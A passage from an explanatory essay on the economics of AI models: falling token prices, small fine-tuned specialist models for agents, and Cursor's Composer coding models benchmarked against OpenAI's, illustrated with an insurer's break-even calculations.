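But these are prices for passing benchmarks, and developers may train cheap models on similar questions. Epoch AI also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. A model that answers science questions for 0.04 cents may be much worse than its predecessor at reading an insurance contract. The estimates also assume that buyers always switch to the cheapest adequate model. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports the researchers' warning that real users don't, and so save less.

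*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much switching to newer models matters. The listed token prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of a token at constant capability, estimated by a regression across all the models on sale, fell by about 40% a year. New models accounted for the entire difference because they offered more capability at similar prices. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave rates between 29% and 59%, and the main index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also found slower declines than the benchmark studies, with token prices halving in 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

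Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but he couldn't tell from his data whether it had fallen or risen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His result therefore doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman's.

These findings lead to opposite decisions for the insurer with 100,000 tasks a month. If it stays with one general model whose price falls 7% a year, the specialist pays for itself in a little over 10 months. If it keeps switching general models and the savings on benchmarks carry over to claims, the specialist never pays for itself. But the example leaves out the upkeep that switching requires, because the insurer has to test each new model on old claims and probably revise the prompts.

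An insurer that always wants the best model can't expect its bills to fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Small specialised models

Building a specialist can cost much less if the model is small. Peter Belcak and his co-authors at NVIDIA argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models should do most of the work inside agents. They call a model small if it can run on a consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

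Belcak and colleagues argue mainly that an agent uses very little of what a large model can do. The harness breaks the job into narrow, repetitive steps, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. Other software usually has to read the output, and a small model fine-tuned on one format is less likely to answer in another. They say that serving a model with 7 billion weights costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on a graphics processor.

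They also describe how to convert an existing agent. The developer records the calls that the agent makes to the large model, removes personal information and groups similar calls together. For each group, the developer fine-tunes a small model on the recorded examples, with 10,000 to 100,000 usually being enough, and then repeats the process as new records come in. The insurer could start with a general model this month and let it produce the training data for its own replacement. (It would first have to check that the supplier's terms allow this.)

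NVIDIA has a commercial interest here because the paper recommends the company's small models and its software for running them, although the paper states in a footnote that the views are the authors' own. The cost comparison is between large and small models. A small general model with a good prompt costs as little to run as a fine-tuned one of the same size, so the saving is a reason to fine-tune only if the small model can't do the job without fine-tuning.

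Belcak and colleagues leave open the objection that large suppliers can spread their costs over many customers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the insurer rents a server for 2 dollars an hour, or 1,460 dollars a month. With 100,000 tasks a month, the server costs about 1.5 cents a task. With 5,000, it costs 29 cents, which is more than the general model in the break-even example. The insurer also needs staff to keep the server running. Belcak and colleagues reply that better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure are reducing these costs, but accept that the answer depends on the case.

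Testing is also harder, because an agent built from ten small models needs tests for each model as well as a test of the whole agent. Small error rates can compound over the ten steps, as in any long task. When the insurer changes its claim form, it may have to retrain several of the models.

Narrow models also lose breadth. Belcak and colleagues answer that an agent can call a large model when a task needs general reasoning, and the survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends the same arrangement. If the small model tries every claim at 0.02 dollars and passes one in ten to the general model at 0.22, the average cost is

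$$0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.22 = 0.042 \text{ dollars}.$$

This keeps almost 90% of the saving, but it works only if the difficult claims can be identified. Training on routine claims may make a model both wrong about an unusual claim and confident in its answer.

### Codex and Composer

Specialized coding models are good candidates to earn back their cost, because many developers use coding agents and notice delays. In the Pokémon races, too, much of the specialists' lead came from acting faster. OpenAI has sold separate coding models under the name Codex. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its own models, called Composer.

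Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built the model it released in March. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open general model by Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. It then used RL on realistic coding tasks, inside a copy of the harness customers use. Cursor also trained extra layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model write faster.

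To discourage slow work, Cursor subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}.$$

Here $x$ measures effort, combining the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, chosen only for illustration, the first three units of effort deduct 2 points, but three more units after the first 99 deduct only 0.3. The penalty therefore pushes the model to finish easy requests quickly but does little to make it cut long jobs short.

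The table gives percentage scores that Cursor measured in its own harness. CursorBench consists of tasks from its engineers' real work.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base model) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 60.5 |
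| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, on Cursor's own test. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is less certain, because Moonshot, using a different setup, reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, almost the same as Composer 2's score. Specialisation seems to have helped most on work that resembles what Cursor's customers do. Cursor also reports that Composer 2's cost per task was similar to that of much smaller models, but Cursor chose both the tasks and the harness.

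The OpenAI rows suggest that a specialist's lead can be brief. GPT-5.3 Codex beat the general GPT-5.2 on all three tests, and the general GPT-5.4 then beat GPT-5.3 Codex on all three. The last difference is small, and Codex leads by 77.3 to 75.1 in OpenAI's own Terminal-Bench figures. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had included its Codex training in its main models, but GPT-5.4 could have improved for other reasons.

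Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, built on the same version of Kimi K2.5. *Model Drop*, a newsletter, lists it at 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, level with Claude Opus 4.7 but far behind GPT-5.5's 82.7%. On CursorBench it scored 63.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at its default setting. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on both time and cost per task. That ranking is better evidence than Cursor's own tests that a specialist can be fast and cheap while staying close to the best general models, though it predates GPT-6 Astra.

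Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The faster version, the default for interactive work, costs six times as much. An insurer whose claims can wait overnight doesn't need the faster version.

Staying close to the general models has also taken continual investment. Cursor says its own additional training accounts for 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, and that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Few insurers could justify a similar investment, but they could reuse their tasks, tests and harness from one version to the next, as Cursor does.

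Suppose 150,000 of the 200,000 dollars in the break-even example went to cleaning old claims and writing tests. The insurer could train a newer base model for the remaining 50,000 dollars, or less if a better base needs fewer examples, as the pretrained robots did. If the new specialist again saved 20,000 dollars a month, it would pay for itself in two and a half months. The insurer could also use the same tests to check whether the newer model, with a good prompt, made retraining unnecessary.
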